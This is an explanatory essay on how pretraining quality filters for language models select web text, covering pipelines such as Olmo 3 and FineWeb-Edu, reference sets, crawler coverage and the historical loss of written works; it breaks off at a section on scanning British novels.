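# Whose writing pretraining quality filters keep, and what models learn from it

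## What quality filters do and how one can be audited

A large language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Most of that text comes from the web. Developers start with a pool of pages, usually from Common Crawl (a public archive of web snapshots), and run it through a series of quality filters, which are automatic rules and models that determine which documents stay. Many of these filters use a classifier that estimates how closely a page resembles books, encyclopedia articles, news or textbooks, and scores it accordingly. Developers remove pages that score below a cut-off from the training data.

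The examples on the other side of that comparison come from writers whom publishers, critics, librarians and scanning projects had selected long before any engineer used their work as a standard of good prose. Critics of filtering make three claims, often together: that filters keep some people's writing more often than other people's, that this preference comes from the archives that supplied their examples, and that the finished model values different things as a result. Counts of kept and dropped pages can settle the first claim. The second needs a record of what the archives hold, and the third needs experiments on trained models.

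### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a retired nurse in rural Ohio writes a blog post of about 600 words on how she bottles peaches. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes its pipeline in enough detail to trace what would happen to the post.

The page about peaches enters as one of 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Software strips out the page's code and leaves the text. A blocklist then removes addresses known for spam or adult content, and other simple rules remove pages that are too short or too long, full of symbols, or very repetitive. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of machine-generated text, lists the thresholds that an earlier open corpus, Dolma, used for rules of this kind. A page needs between 50 and 100,000 words, a median word length between 3 and 10 characters,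 and at least two of eight very common English words such as "the" and "of". The page about peaches passes easily, but a 40-word poem would be removed as too short.

Next, a small classifier predicts each document's language, and the pipeline removes those not classified as English. After that and some sentence-level checks, 38.8 billion documents remain, about 15% of the original number. Deduplication then removes exact copies (67% of the remaining documents), near-copies (23% of the rest) and long passages that recur across pages, leaving 9.7 billion documents. The pipeline keeps the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies, so if a recipe site has copied the nurse's post, the pipeline may keep the copy instead of the original.

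This is the first step that scores the writing. One classifier assigns the post to one of 24 topics, and another gives it a quality score. The pipeline then sorts the pages within each topic into 20 tiers, so it compares the post only with other pages on its topic.

The last step, the training mix, sets how often the model sees each page. *Olmo 3* gives an example curve that drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. The developers chose each topic's share of the mix separately, based on experiments with many small models. The result heavily favored science and software, so the nurse's chances of inclusion depend partly on cooking's share. The final mix drew text from 3.15 billion web documents, about a third of the distinct pages and a little over 1% of all the pages that entered the pipeline.

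Other developers order the steps differently. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish model, puts the language check before the rules and duplicate removal at the very end. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, reports how many tokens (words or pieces of words) remained after each stage. Its English web text stood at 47.0 trillion tokens after duplicate removal. Simple rules cut that to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. The rules removed about four times as much as the classifier, so an audit that looks only at the classifier will miss most of the text removed after deduplication. In a Portuguese project, *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), 5.39 billion archived records had shrunk to 148 million before any quality classifier ran.

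The rules also remove useful text. Reflection's developers applied the usual thresholds to the mathematical, scientific and programming pages they had chosen to keep, and found that the thresholds would have removed 80 to 88% of that text. This is why they had processed those pages separately.

### Three kinds of filter

Rules and word lists are the oldest kind of quality filter and the easiest to inspect, since anyone can read the threshold or the list. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of C4, a widely used corpus whose makers relied on lists of banned sites and banned words. Rules are good at catching broken pages but poor at catching fluent text with little substance. *FLUX* (2026) calls such text "semantically weak content" and argues that a pipeline typically needs a classifier to catch it.

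*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to build a classifier-based quality filter. The developer collects a small reference set of trusted documents, draws a sample from the pool, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. A new page's quality score is the classifier's estimate of how likely the page is to belong with the trusted documents, and the developer keeps the top-scoring share. Some version of this method filtered the training data for GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM. The method is convenient because nobody has to write down what good writing is, but it is also hard to argue with because the definition lies entirely in the choice of examples.

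For the newest kind of filter, someone writes a prompt that explains what counts as quality, a strong language model grades a sample of pages, and a small classifier learns to predict the grades and then scores the whole pool. Reflection did this with several hundred thousand graded pages, and *From Data to Device* (2026) reports the same approach for German, with pages graded for educational value. An auditor can at least read the prompt's definition of quality. But the grades also reflect preferences the grading model learned in pretraining, from text that had very probably passed through earlier filters.

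These filters disagree about what quality is. *Beam Model Technical Report* compared two popular public classifiers with its own language-model judge on an ordinary sample of web pages. It measured how often each classifier ranked a page the judge would keep above a page the judge would drop, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier from DCLM, an open data project whose examples are mostly question-and-answer text, scored 0.60. The one from FineWeb-Edu, which looks for educational value, scored 0.66. A finding about one quality filter may therefore not hold for another, whether or not the judge is right.

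### Quality is not the same as harmlessness

Quality filters and toxicity filters are different, though discussions of pretraining data often treat them as the same. A toxicity filter looks for hateful, sexual or dangerous content, however well or badly it is written. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a typical one, a classifier that uses no reference set of good writing. Its developers trained it on web pages labeled for harm, which they drew from a set of 258,000.

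Quality filters and harm filters are easy to confuse because both act on the same pool of text, both may be classifiers, and a list of banned words can serve either purpose. But their effects differ. A well-edited racist essay can score higher on quality than a kind but clumsy forum post. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filtering strategies and found that quality filters do not necessarily remove harmful text, and that harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

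A quality score does not measure whether a text is true. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on news articles. They found no significant difference in score between factually reliable and unreliable outlets.

### Why developers filter, and what they gain

Developers filter because training on each token costs money for computation, and much of the web is menus, spam and fragments. They usually report the benefit as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more computation the rival method would need for the same result. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple paper based on more than 500 trained models, reports a multiplier for its own selection method of 4.7 over the same kind of web text without selection and 2.1 over DCLM's selected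 data. Reflection reports 1.35 for its classifier against DCLM's. Simpler comparisons also show a benefit. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on filtered text did better across eight standard tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same size, and in the German experiments the model trained on rejected text did worst.

I think these gains are real, but they are specific to certain benchmarks. Apple's researchers say that every selection method has a target, which in practice is the set of benchmarks developers use to check their progress. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering generally raised scores on school science questions but often left models no better at predicting the trusted documents themselves. A filter can therefore raise exam scores without selecting writing that is good in any wider sense.

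The gains also depend on budget.

The same Apple study found that small training runs did best on the top 3% of the pool, while runs a thousand times larger did best on the top 30%. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested a more extreme case in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models of several sizes for many passes over a small random sample of Common Crawl and over five increasingly filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample, even though the test texts came from cleaned and educational collections, which should have favored filtered training.

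Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a full-sized pool of 240 trillion tokens, the crossover may come at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so reaching the crossover would take some 300,000 times as much computation. Developers will therefore go on filtering for a while. But if the result holds at scale, a model could have learned from much of the text that filters discard, and leaving it out is a way to save computation.

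### Register, language ideology and disposition

A register is a way of writing tied to a situation. The nurse's post says "I always use the wide jars", while an encyclopedia would give nearly the same information by saying that wide-mouthed jars are common. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, Gururangan and colleagues found that pieces with a first- or second-person pronoun had quality scores about 5 percentage points lower, with topic and length held constant.

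They explain such patterns with a term from sociolinguistics. A language ideology is a shared, often unspoken belief about which ways of using language are better or more correct, such as the belief that careful writing is impersonal. A filter can reflect this belief even if no engineer holds it. Ziems and colleagues note that when Wikipedia is the standard, filtering mostly preserves Standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal third person. Gururangan and colleagues argue that nobody can build a corpus without adopting some language ideology. If they are right, finding one in a filter doesn't by itself show wrongdoing, and it is more useful to ask whether the ideology suits the model's purpose.

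A disposition is a stable tendency in what a trained model says, prefers or does across many prompts. For example, a model would have a disposition if it replaced people's chatty sentences with formal ones whenever they asked it to improve a draft, whatever the subject and however they phrased the request. One stiff reply would not be a disposition, and a low score for the nurse's post does not show that any model has one. Post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, could also create or remove a disposition.

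### Retention rates and comparison populations

To show that a filter treats groups of writers unequally, an auditor needs each group's retention rate, which is the share of its documents that the filter keeps. If a filter keeps 300 of 1,000 rural blog posts and 450 of 1,000 urban ones, the rates are 30% and 45%. Engineers often use "retention rate" to mean the share of the whole pool that the filter keeps. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses it this way when it tests rates of 10% and 20%. An overall rate of 10% is compatible with almost any division between groups, so it doesn't show whether the filter treats them unequally.

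Rates by author group are hard to measure because web pages rarely include facts about their authors. The data statement in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) lists the demographics of the dataset's writers as unknown and not recoverable. Auditors instead use writing whose origin they can trace, such as school newspapers they can match to a postcode.

Retention rates don't measure the imbalance already present in the pool being filtered. Common Crawl is not a random sample of the web, and Ziems and colleagues point out that an active minority of users writes most of what is on the web. A filter with identical retention rates for everyone would preserve that imbalance. Whether the resulting corpus counts as skewed depends on the comparison population, meaning the writing or writers it is measured against. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures from 2018 in which racial minorities made up 37% of the American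 population, 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders. If minority journalists wrote 17% of the articles in a news corpus, their share would match that of newsroom staff but be less than half the minority share of the population.

The table works through an invented case, a corpus that takes 20% of its text from one group of writers.

| Comparison population | Group's share of it | Corpus share divided by group's share | How the corpus looks |
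|---|---|---|---|
| All speakers of the language | 40% | 0.5 | Heavily skewed against the group |
| All writers, including people who only post online | 25% | 0.8 | Somewhat skewed against it |
| All published titles | 20% | 1.0 | Fair |
| All reading (titles weighted by how much people read them) | 10% | 2.0 | Skewed in its favour |

Which of the four rows to use depends on the purpose of the audit. Someone who wants a model to understand everyone who talks to it has reason to compare with speakers. Published titles are the wrong baseline for someone who suspects publishers of bias, because the titles would already reflect that bias.

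### The order of an audit

An audit begins with the texts or grading prompt the classifier learned from. The auditor asks who chose the contents of the archive behind those examples and what was left out. The auditor then checks the cut-off, since the same scores can exclude many more people at a strict threshold than at a loose one. The next step is to run work by writers of known background through the filter and compare retention rates. A gap might come from subject matter, length or style, so the following test keeps the content fixed and varies the style. Training models on differently filtered text and testing their dispositions is expensive, and it makes little sense before the auditor knows what the filter changed. The last step is to try new examples, a different cut-off or a different mix, and measure how much each change reduces the model's abilities.

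## Choosing the examples of good writing

Developers of a classifier-based filter first choose the texts it will learn from. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM project, defines high-quality data in the usual way, as human-written text that "has likely gone through an editing process". DCLM's own reference set doesn't fit this definition, because a language model wrote part of it and the rest consists of Reddit posts that no editor saw. Reference sets have changed a great deal since 2020, and some criticisms that were fair then no longer apply to current filters.

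### Wikipedia, books and Reddit links

OpenAI's 2020 reference set for GPT-3 combined Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. OpenAI didn't say where its books came from, so Gururangan and colleagues used a collection called Books3 when they rebuilt the filter. They took equal amounts of text from the three sources.

Wikipedia is large, free to reuse and easy to download, and its editors aim to cover all of human knowledge. Anyone can edit it, but a fairly small number of people have written most of it. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing a lasting gender imbalance among the editors and a shortage of editors from rural areas, which Wikipedia also covers less thoroughly. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are American presidents, two are major figures in Christianity, and the other is Queen Victoria.

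"Books" can mean very different things. Google trained its language model BERT partly on BookCorpus, which holds 7,185 self-published novels that no publisher had selected. Critics have complained of copyright violations, poor quality control and a lack of documentation. Books3 is much larger and seems to come from a torrent (a file-sharing download) of hundreds of thousands of copyrighted ebooks. In a preliminary count, Gururangan and colleagues found that its most common authors, including Danielle Steel and L. Ron Hubbard, were American and British writers, especially of romance, mystery and children's books.

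That counts against the argument that filters pass on the taste of the literary establishment. Books3 is not a canon, meaning a set of works that critics, teachers and prize juries consider worth keeping and studying. Publishers presumably chose most of its books because they expected them to sell. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the rebuilt filter's scores didn't correlate with literary awards. If GPT-3's filter inherited any taste in books, it was probably closer to popular taste than to a prize jury's.

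The Reddit links go back to GPT-2, for which OpenAI collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. This gave it many human judgments for free. The original collection is unavailable, so researchers study a replica called OpenWebText. Gururangan and colleagues counted 311,000 web domains in it and found that 1% of them supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* each supplied 1.5%, followed by the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. Journalists wrote many of the pages these users chose, and editors had typically approved the news stories before Reddit users voted on them.

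### Questions and answers

DCLM's developers tried a different kind of example. Some came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses generated by a language model for training assistants. Others came from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the developers paired the forum's questions with their highest-voted answers.

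To compare their reference set with older choices, the developers built four classifiers that differed only in the reference set used. They kept the top 10% of the pool according to each classifier, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result.

| Reference set | Average over 22 core tasks | MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
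| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Reddit links alone | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Random guessing gets about 25% on MMLU, so we can learn little about the three older reference sets from the last column. The average over the core tasks is more informative, and it is clearly higher with the new examples. But many of these tasks consist of questions with short answers, and a filter that selects questions and answers will keep text that resembles the test. The higher average therefore doesn't show that forum answers are better writing than Wikipedia.

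The developers did check a related worry, that the filter merely brings forward gains a model would later get from learning to follow instructions. They found that a model trained on the filtered data still improves when it learns to follow instructions.

A classifier's scores can also be strange for kinds of text that its reference set leaves out. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, ran several popular classifiers on pages in many languages. DCLM's classifier, which was trained on English examples, gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites a median of 0.0005. A classifier from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC project, also trained on English, scored English sites higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English ones. These differences do little harm if a language check has already removed the non-English pages, as in Olmo 3's pipeline, but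 they would badly mislead anyone who ranked a multilingual pool by these scores.

### Grades from a language model

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built the other widely used filter. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 grade about 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching. They trained a classifier on those grades and used it to score FineWeb, a cleaned web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They kept the pages that scored at least 3, and those 1.3 trillion tokens became FineWeb-Edu.

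Under the grading prompt, a page can earn up to five points, one at a time. It gets the first for basic information relevant to education, even if it also contains advertisements, and the second for addressing educational matters, even superficially or in a muddled way. The third point determines whether the page is kept. To earn it, the page must be coherent and introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula", like an introductory section of a textbook. For the fourth, it must have "a clear and consistent writing style" and resemble a textbook chapter. The fifth is for outstanding material that perfectly suits primary or grade school. Penedo and colleagues chose such a low school level because they didn't want Llama 3 to favor highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

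Few pages earn a third point. The model card for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* gives Llama 3's grades for a sample of 46,867 pages. About 57% earned one point, 9% earned three or more, and only 125 earned all five. The nurse's post on bottling peaches would probably earn only one or two points, for useful information, since few school curricula cover bottling.

This reference set has no clear author. The graded pages came from a random sample of one 2024 crawl, so all kinds of people wrote them. The selection depended on a short prompt and how Llama 3 applied it. The method clearly helps on school-like tests. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, after training on FineWeb-Edu, compared with 46% after training on plain FineWeb.

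The filter also increased the share of the corpus about education, history and politics, and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel. It may respond to style too. According to the model card, academic-looking text might score higher, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a page in Wikipedia's style can raise its score.

### What open projects use now

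Open projects from 2025 and 2026 mostly reuse these two filters or copy their methods. The Allen Institute's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tried both and chose DCLM's classifier for its high-quality web text. The institute's *Olmo 3* trained a new classifier on DCLM's examples plus two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat.

Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues at IBM (2025) relied more on synthetic examples in *GneissWeb*. They combined DCLM's classifier with one of their own, which they trained on 200,000 positive examples. Mixtral, a language model, wrote 190,000 of these as textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles. The other 10,000 were web pages that a larger version of Mixtral had graded highly for educational value.

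Other teams have adapted the grading method. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used the Chinese model Qwen2.5 to grade 700,000 Portuguese documents. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar 0-to-5 scale for school use, but trained its scorer on human-annotated examples. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) replaces the single grade with separate scores for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, and keeps only documents above the median on all three, about 16% of the total. It started from a version of FineWeb-Edu, though, so Hugging Face's filter had already removed most of the web.

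Some developers do no quality filtering of their own. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's selections unchanged. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Italian company's model, also relied on the dataset creators' quality filters. FineWeb-Edu made up 52% of the tokens in the first stage of that model's pretraining, 48% in the second and 21% in the third. About half of the training text in the first two stages, which were the largest, was therefore selected using a prompt that Hugging Face wrote in 2024 to find material for schoolchildren.

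Books have nearly disappeared from the training text of some of these projects too. *Olmo 3*'s final mix is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs and 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks, with the rest mostly code and mathematics. The mix has no category for books. In the trials for OLMo 2, books from Project Gutenberg made up about 1% of the mixes that contained them.

An experiment in *DataComp-LM* suggests why developers could do without them. Meta's first Llama model took about a third of its text from Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and a question-and-answer site. Adding text from these sources in the same proportions to three less carefully filtered web collections raised small models' scores by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but adding it to DataComp-LM's filtered web text lowered scores by 1.2 points. The experiment didn't test books separately, so it doesn't show whether they helped or hurt.

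Some training data still includes the older sources. NVIDIA used OpenWebText to train *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and counted Wikipedia among its high-quality datasets. Some formally published writing is also returning as PDFs. Hugging Face says it turned to PDFs for *FinePDFs* (2025) after it had effectively exhausted Common Crawl's ordinary web pages. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA filtered that collection for quality and gave it extra weight in the last quarter of pretraining. The PDFs in *Olmo 3* came from a crawl that started from academic sites and didn't bypass paywalls, so they are very different from the romances and mysteries in Books3.

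Synthetic text further complicates authorship. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) draws on Nemotron-CC, which includes machine-made rewrites of web pages, and uses far more synthetic text than original pages from the high-quality tiers. A page written by a person can pass such a filter but reach the model only as a machine's rewrite.

### Do filters favor published-looking text?

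GPT-3's filter largely favors published prose by design, because its examples were books, an encyclopedia and a great deal of professional journalism. DCLM's filter doesn't seem to. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that most raise a page's DCLM score, including "Answer:", "assistant.", "ELI5" and "Edit:", which Reddit users put before a correction. These are typical of forums and chatbots and rare in printed books.

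FineWeb-Edu is a harder case, since its prompt mentions textbooks twice. Penedo and colleagues trained models on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The FineWeb-Edu models were slightly worse at predicting books, with a perplexity of 24.0 compared with 22.1 for the FineWeb models. They should have been better if the filter selected for published prose in general. They were also worse on Reddit posts (29.9 compared with 23.8), but better on research papers from the arXiv archive (23.4 compared with 32.3).

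The results also varied within Wikipedia, where the style is fairly constant. Perplexity fell from 12.7 to 9.9 on articles about mathematics and logic but rose from 13.7 to 19.0 on articles about the arts and entertainment. Penedo and colleagues deliberately did not remove any overlap between training and test texts, so part of each difference may come from test passages that the filter kept in the training data. Still, the pattern fits a preference for academic and school subjects much better than a preference for publishing.

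Any remaining link to books would have to come partly through the graders. Llama 3 may have learned what good prose looks like from published books and then applied that standard to web pages. This is plausible, but the filter papers offer only indirect evidence for it. The training data for Meta's first Llama model included books. Penedo and colleagues say that Llama 3's training data are not public, and Emami Gohari and colleagues say the same of both Llama 3 and Mixtral.

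Proof that Llama 3 was trained on books wouldn't show that the books affected its grades. Testing that would require two models that differed only in whether they were trained on books, with both grading the same pages. Outsiders can't run that experiment on Llama 3 without its training data. The influence of textbooks is easier to establish, because Hugging Face's staff wrote them into the grading criteria. IBM's filter has an even more direct link, since many of its positive examples are a language model's imitations of textbooks and stories.

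### What the crawler brings back

A filter can only choose from pages that a crawler has fetched. Common Crawl can't fetch everything, so it prioritizes sites with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. A nurse's blog that hardly anyone links to would rank low.

Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, compared how fully the crawler had covered 5.7 million sites with how many of their pages passed IBM's GneissWeb filter. The correlation was −0.08, so the crawler covers sites the filter favors no more thoroughly than others. He estimates that each crawl he examined missed tens of millions of high-scoring pages whose addresses Common Crawl already knew. In his simulations, fetching sites in order of centrality reached about half as many top-level domains (endings such as .com or .de) as fetching them in random order.

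Many site owners also use a file called robots.txt to state where crawlers may go. Compliance is voluntary, but recent studies found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) collected these files from the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% of the sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% blocked OpenAI's crawler. Only 4.0% of shopping sites blocked it, compared with more than 14% of entertainment sites and of news and politics sites.

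News outlets differ sharply in whether they block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched 3,668 outlets with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Among those with a high rating for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 8.4% of those with a mixed rating and 3.7% of those with a low one. Politically neutral outlets blocked it most often (58.0%), followed by left-leaning outlets (19.6%) and right-leaning ones (4.1%). These figures don't translate directly into gaps in open corpora, which depend on Common Crawl's crawler and not OpenAI's. But when the researchers sorted about 15,000 sites by the politics of their audiences, sites with balanced audiences blocked both crawlers more often than sites with partisan ones.

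As expected, the share of FineWeb's tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell between its 2020 and 2025 releases, from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, a relative increase of about 12%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused these changes. The size of the partisan shift is uncertain, because their closing discussion gives much larger increases between the periods before and after 2023: 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing ones.

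The share of FineWeb that Hugging Face's classifier scores 3 or more for educational quality rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. That is reassuring about the supply of lesson-like text, but not about the supply of reliable news. The increase may not last, because more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains no longer let Common Crawl collect.

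Companies can pay to get past some of these barriers. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers but block others, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute such exceptions to licensing deals. An open project that relies on Common Crawl gets no such exception. Legal restrictions may also cover more text than robots.txt files indicate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an earlier study of C4 in which robots.txt files restricted 5% of the corpus, but the figure rose to 45% once the researchers counted websites' terms of service.

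DCLM's pool largely avoids the recent refusals because it stops at the end of 2022. Its developers left out later pages mainly to keep out machine-generated text. The DCLM portion of the training text for *OPEN-1B*, a 2026 model, therefore includes news from before many of the best outlets began refusing access, but nothing written in the past three years.

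## What publishing, survival and scanning leave out

Before a crawler can fetch the text of an old book, somebody has to write the book, a publisher has to accept it, at least one copy has to survive, and a library has to scan that copy. Some writing is lost at every step. Researchers have measured each step, but on different material: American library books, medieval romances, British novels of the 1830s and Victorian newspapers. Nobody has followed one body of writing through every step, so it would be a mistake to multiply the rates from these studies together.

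In *Silencing the past*, the best-known account of where such gaps come from, Trouillot (2015) argues that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, assemble archives, retrieve facts to tell a story, and decide afterwards what mattered. These moments overlap in practice, and he treats them as conceptual tools, not a fixed sequence.

Trouillot separates them because different silences need different remedies. Historians had forgotten a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution, but the evidence about him was already in the records, so Trouillot only had to rearrange it. The silence about the revolution as a whole was harder to remedy because, he argues, contemporaries had found the revolution unthinkable and so treated it as insignificant in the sources they left. Similarly, a developer who changes a quality filter can recover pages that are in the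 pool, but not a manuscript that nobody printed or a newspaper that nobody scanned.

### Women's share of published books

*The Welfare Effects of Gender-Inclusive Intellectual Property Creation* (Joel Waldfogel, 2023) measures the share of books in the Library of Congress written by women, using the library's 2016 catalog of 8.5 million records. Waldfogel inferred gender by matching authors' first names with official lists of names. He also looked up leading authors who used initials and checked a database of pen names.

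Women wrote about 10% of the library's 19th-century books. Their share had reached only 18% by 1960, but rose to nearly 40% by 2010. Relative to all English speakers, about half of whom are women, women's share of the 19th-century books is about a fifth of what it would be under equal representation.

Women's true shares are probably somewhat higher, because Waldfogel could identify the author's gender for only 72.5% of titles and generally counts the rest in the total. Across the whole catalog, titles known to be by women make up 14.3% of all titles but 19.7% of those for which the author's gender is known.

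It's also hard to say how much of the gap publishers caused. Women who never had time to write, women whose manuscripts publishers rejected and women whose books the library declined are all absent from the catalog. The library selects works it considers important or scholarly. Women's share of new US copyright registrations passed 50% a few years after their share of the library's books had reached nearly 40%, which might mean the library's choices favor men. This is only weak evidence, because some registered works never appear in print and some printed books are never registered.

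Women's share of authorship varies widely by genre. In Waldfogel's data on books sold on Amazon between 2018 and 2021, women wrote 78% of romance titles and 11% of engineering and transport titles. A developer who replaces popular novels with technical books will therefore probably reduce women's share of the text without making any decision about gender.

Women wrote 42% of the titles in the same data but accounted for 53% of the sales, counting only books whose author's gender Waldfogel could identify. A corpus with one copy of each title would therefore contain a smaller share of women's writing than readers buy.

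### Estimating how many works have disappeared

We can't tell from library catalogs how much writing was lost before anyone listed it. The problem is worst for the Middle Ages, when each copy of a story was written by hand and the story was lost with its last copy. People cut up old parchment to strengthen bindings, make small boxes and pack meat.

*Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many medieval tales of heroes and knights in six languages have vanished. It uses a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed. Each story counts as a species, and each surviving manuscript as one sighting of it.

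The method, called Chao1, needs only the number of works known from exactly one copy (f₁) and the number known from exactly two (f₂).

Unseen works ≈ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Suppose scholars know 100 stories from an imaginary country, of which 40 survive in one copy and 20 in two. The formula gives 40² ÷ (2 × 20) = 40 lost stories. The country would once have had about 140 stories, of which 71% survive. If 10 stories survived in one copy instead of 40, the estimate would fall to 2.5. When many works survive in only one copy, many others have probably been lost.

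The formula is easy to justify in the simplest case, where each of the N works that once existed has the same expected number of surviving copies, λ. If copies survive independently and each one rarely does, the expected number of works is Ne^−λ with no surviving copy, Nλe^−λ with one, and Nλ²e^−λ ÷ 2 with two. Squaring the number with one copy and dividing by twice the number with two gives Ne^−λ, the number of lost works.

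Some stories were more popular than others, which tends to make the formula underestimate how many once existed. Kestemont and colleagues therefore treat the result as a minimum, so the survival rates in the table are maximums. They estimated the number of lost manuscripts with an extension of the method that calculates how many more manuscripts scholars would have to find before every missing work turned up.

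| Language | Known works | Known from one copy | Known from two copies | Works surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| All six together | 799 | 326 | 143 | 68.3% | 9.0% |

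Across the six languages, 799 of an estimated 1,170 works survive, but only 3,648 of an estimated 40,600 manuscripts. That manuscript survival rate, about 9%, is fairly close to an earlier estimate of about 7% for ordinary manuscripts, which historians made by checking medieval library catalogs against surviving books.

### Why an even spread of copies protects a literature

French has more known works than any other language in the table, and its stories were very influential, yet by these estimates nearly half of its works have been lost. Irish and Icelandic works survived at much higher rates. Kestemont and colleagues attribute part of the difference to evenness, meaning how equally the copies were spread over the works.

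Two invented literatures each have 10 stories and 100 manuscripts, and every manuscript has a 10% chance of surviving. In the first, each story has 10 copies and a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of losing them all, so on average 6.5 stories survive. In the second, one favorite has 91 copies and the other nine stories have one each. The favorite is almost certain to survive, but each of the others has only a 10% chance, so on average 1.9 stories survive. Both literatures lose the same share of their manuscripts on average, but the second loses far more of its stories because most of its manuscripts are copies of the favorite.

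If people in the Middle Ages preferred a few stories, centuries of fires and damp are enough to make the rare ones disappear, even if no censor or critic acted against them.

Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, checked the French figures with a different method, simulating populations of manuscripts. At every step, each manuscript had some chance of being copied and some chance of being lost. Copying stopped after 250 simulated years, roughly when printing arrived, and losses continued for another 250. The researchers tried many combinations of the two rates to find those that reproduced what scholars know about real French manuscripts, such as how many copies of a work usually survive.

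The best match implied that 40 to 50% of works and only about 1% of manuscripts survive, both lower than Chao1's estimates of 53.5% and 5.4%. When Camps and colleagues applied Chao1 to their simulated manuscripts, where they knew the true survival rate, it overestimated survival by a factor of two. This error may not apply to real manuscripts, because the simulation produced fewer extremely popular texts than medieval France did. Because of this mismatch, they also concluded that chance alone doesn't explain which texts survived.

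Neither method identifies who wrote the missing stories. We can be fairly confident that much medieval fiction is gone, but these estimates give no reason to think that women or poorer writers, for example, lost more of their work than others did.

### Scanning 126 British novels

Printed books survive much better. Publishers in the 19th century often printed thousands of copies, and British law required them to send copies of new books to certain libraries. Most titles from the period still exist somewhere, so scanning is a larger obstacle than survival.

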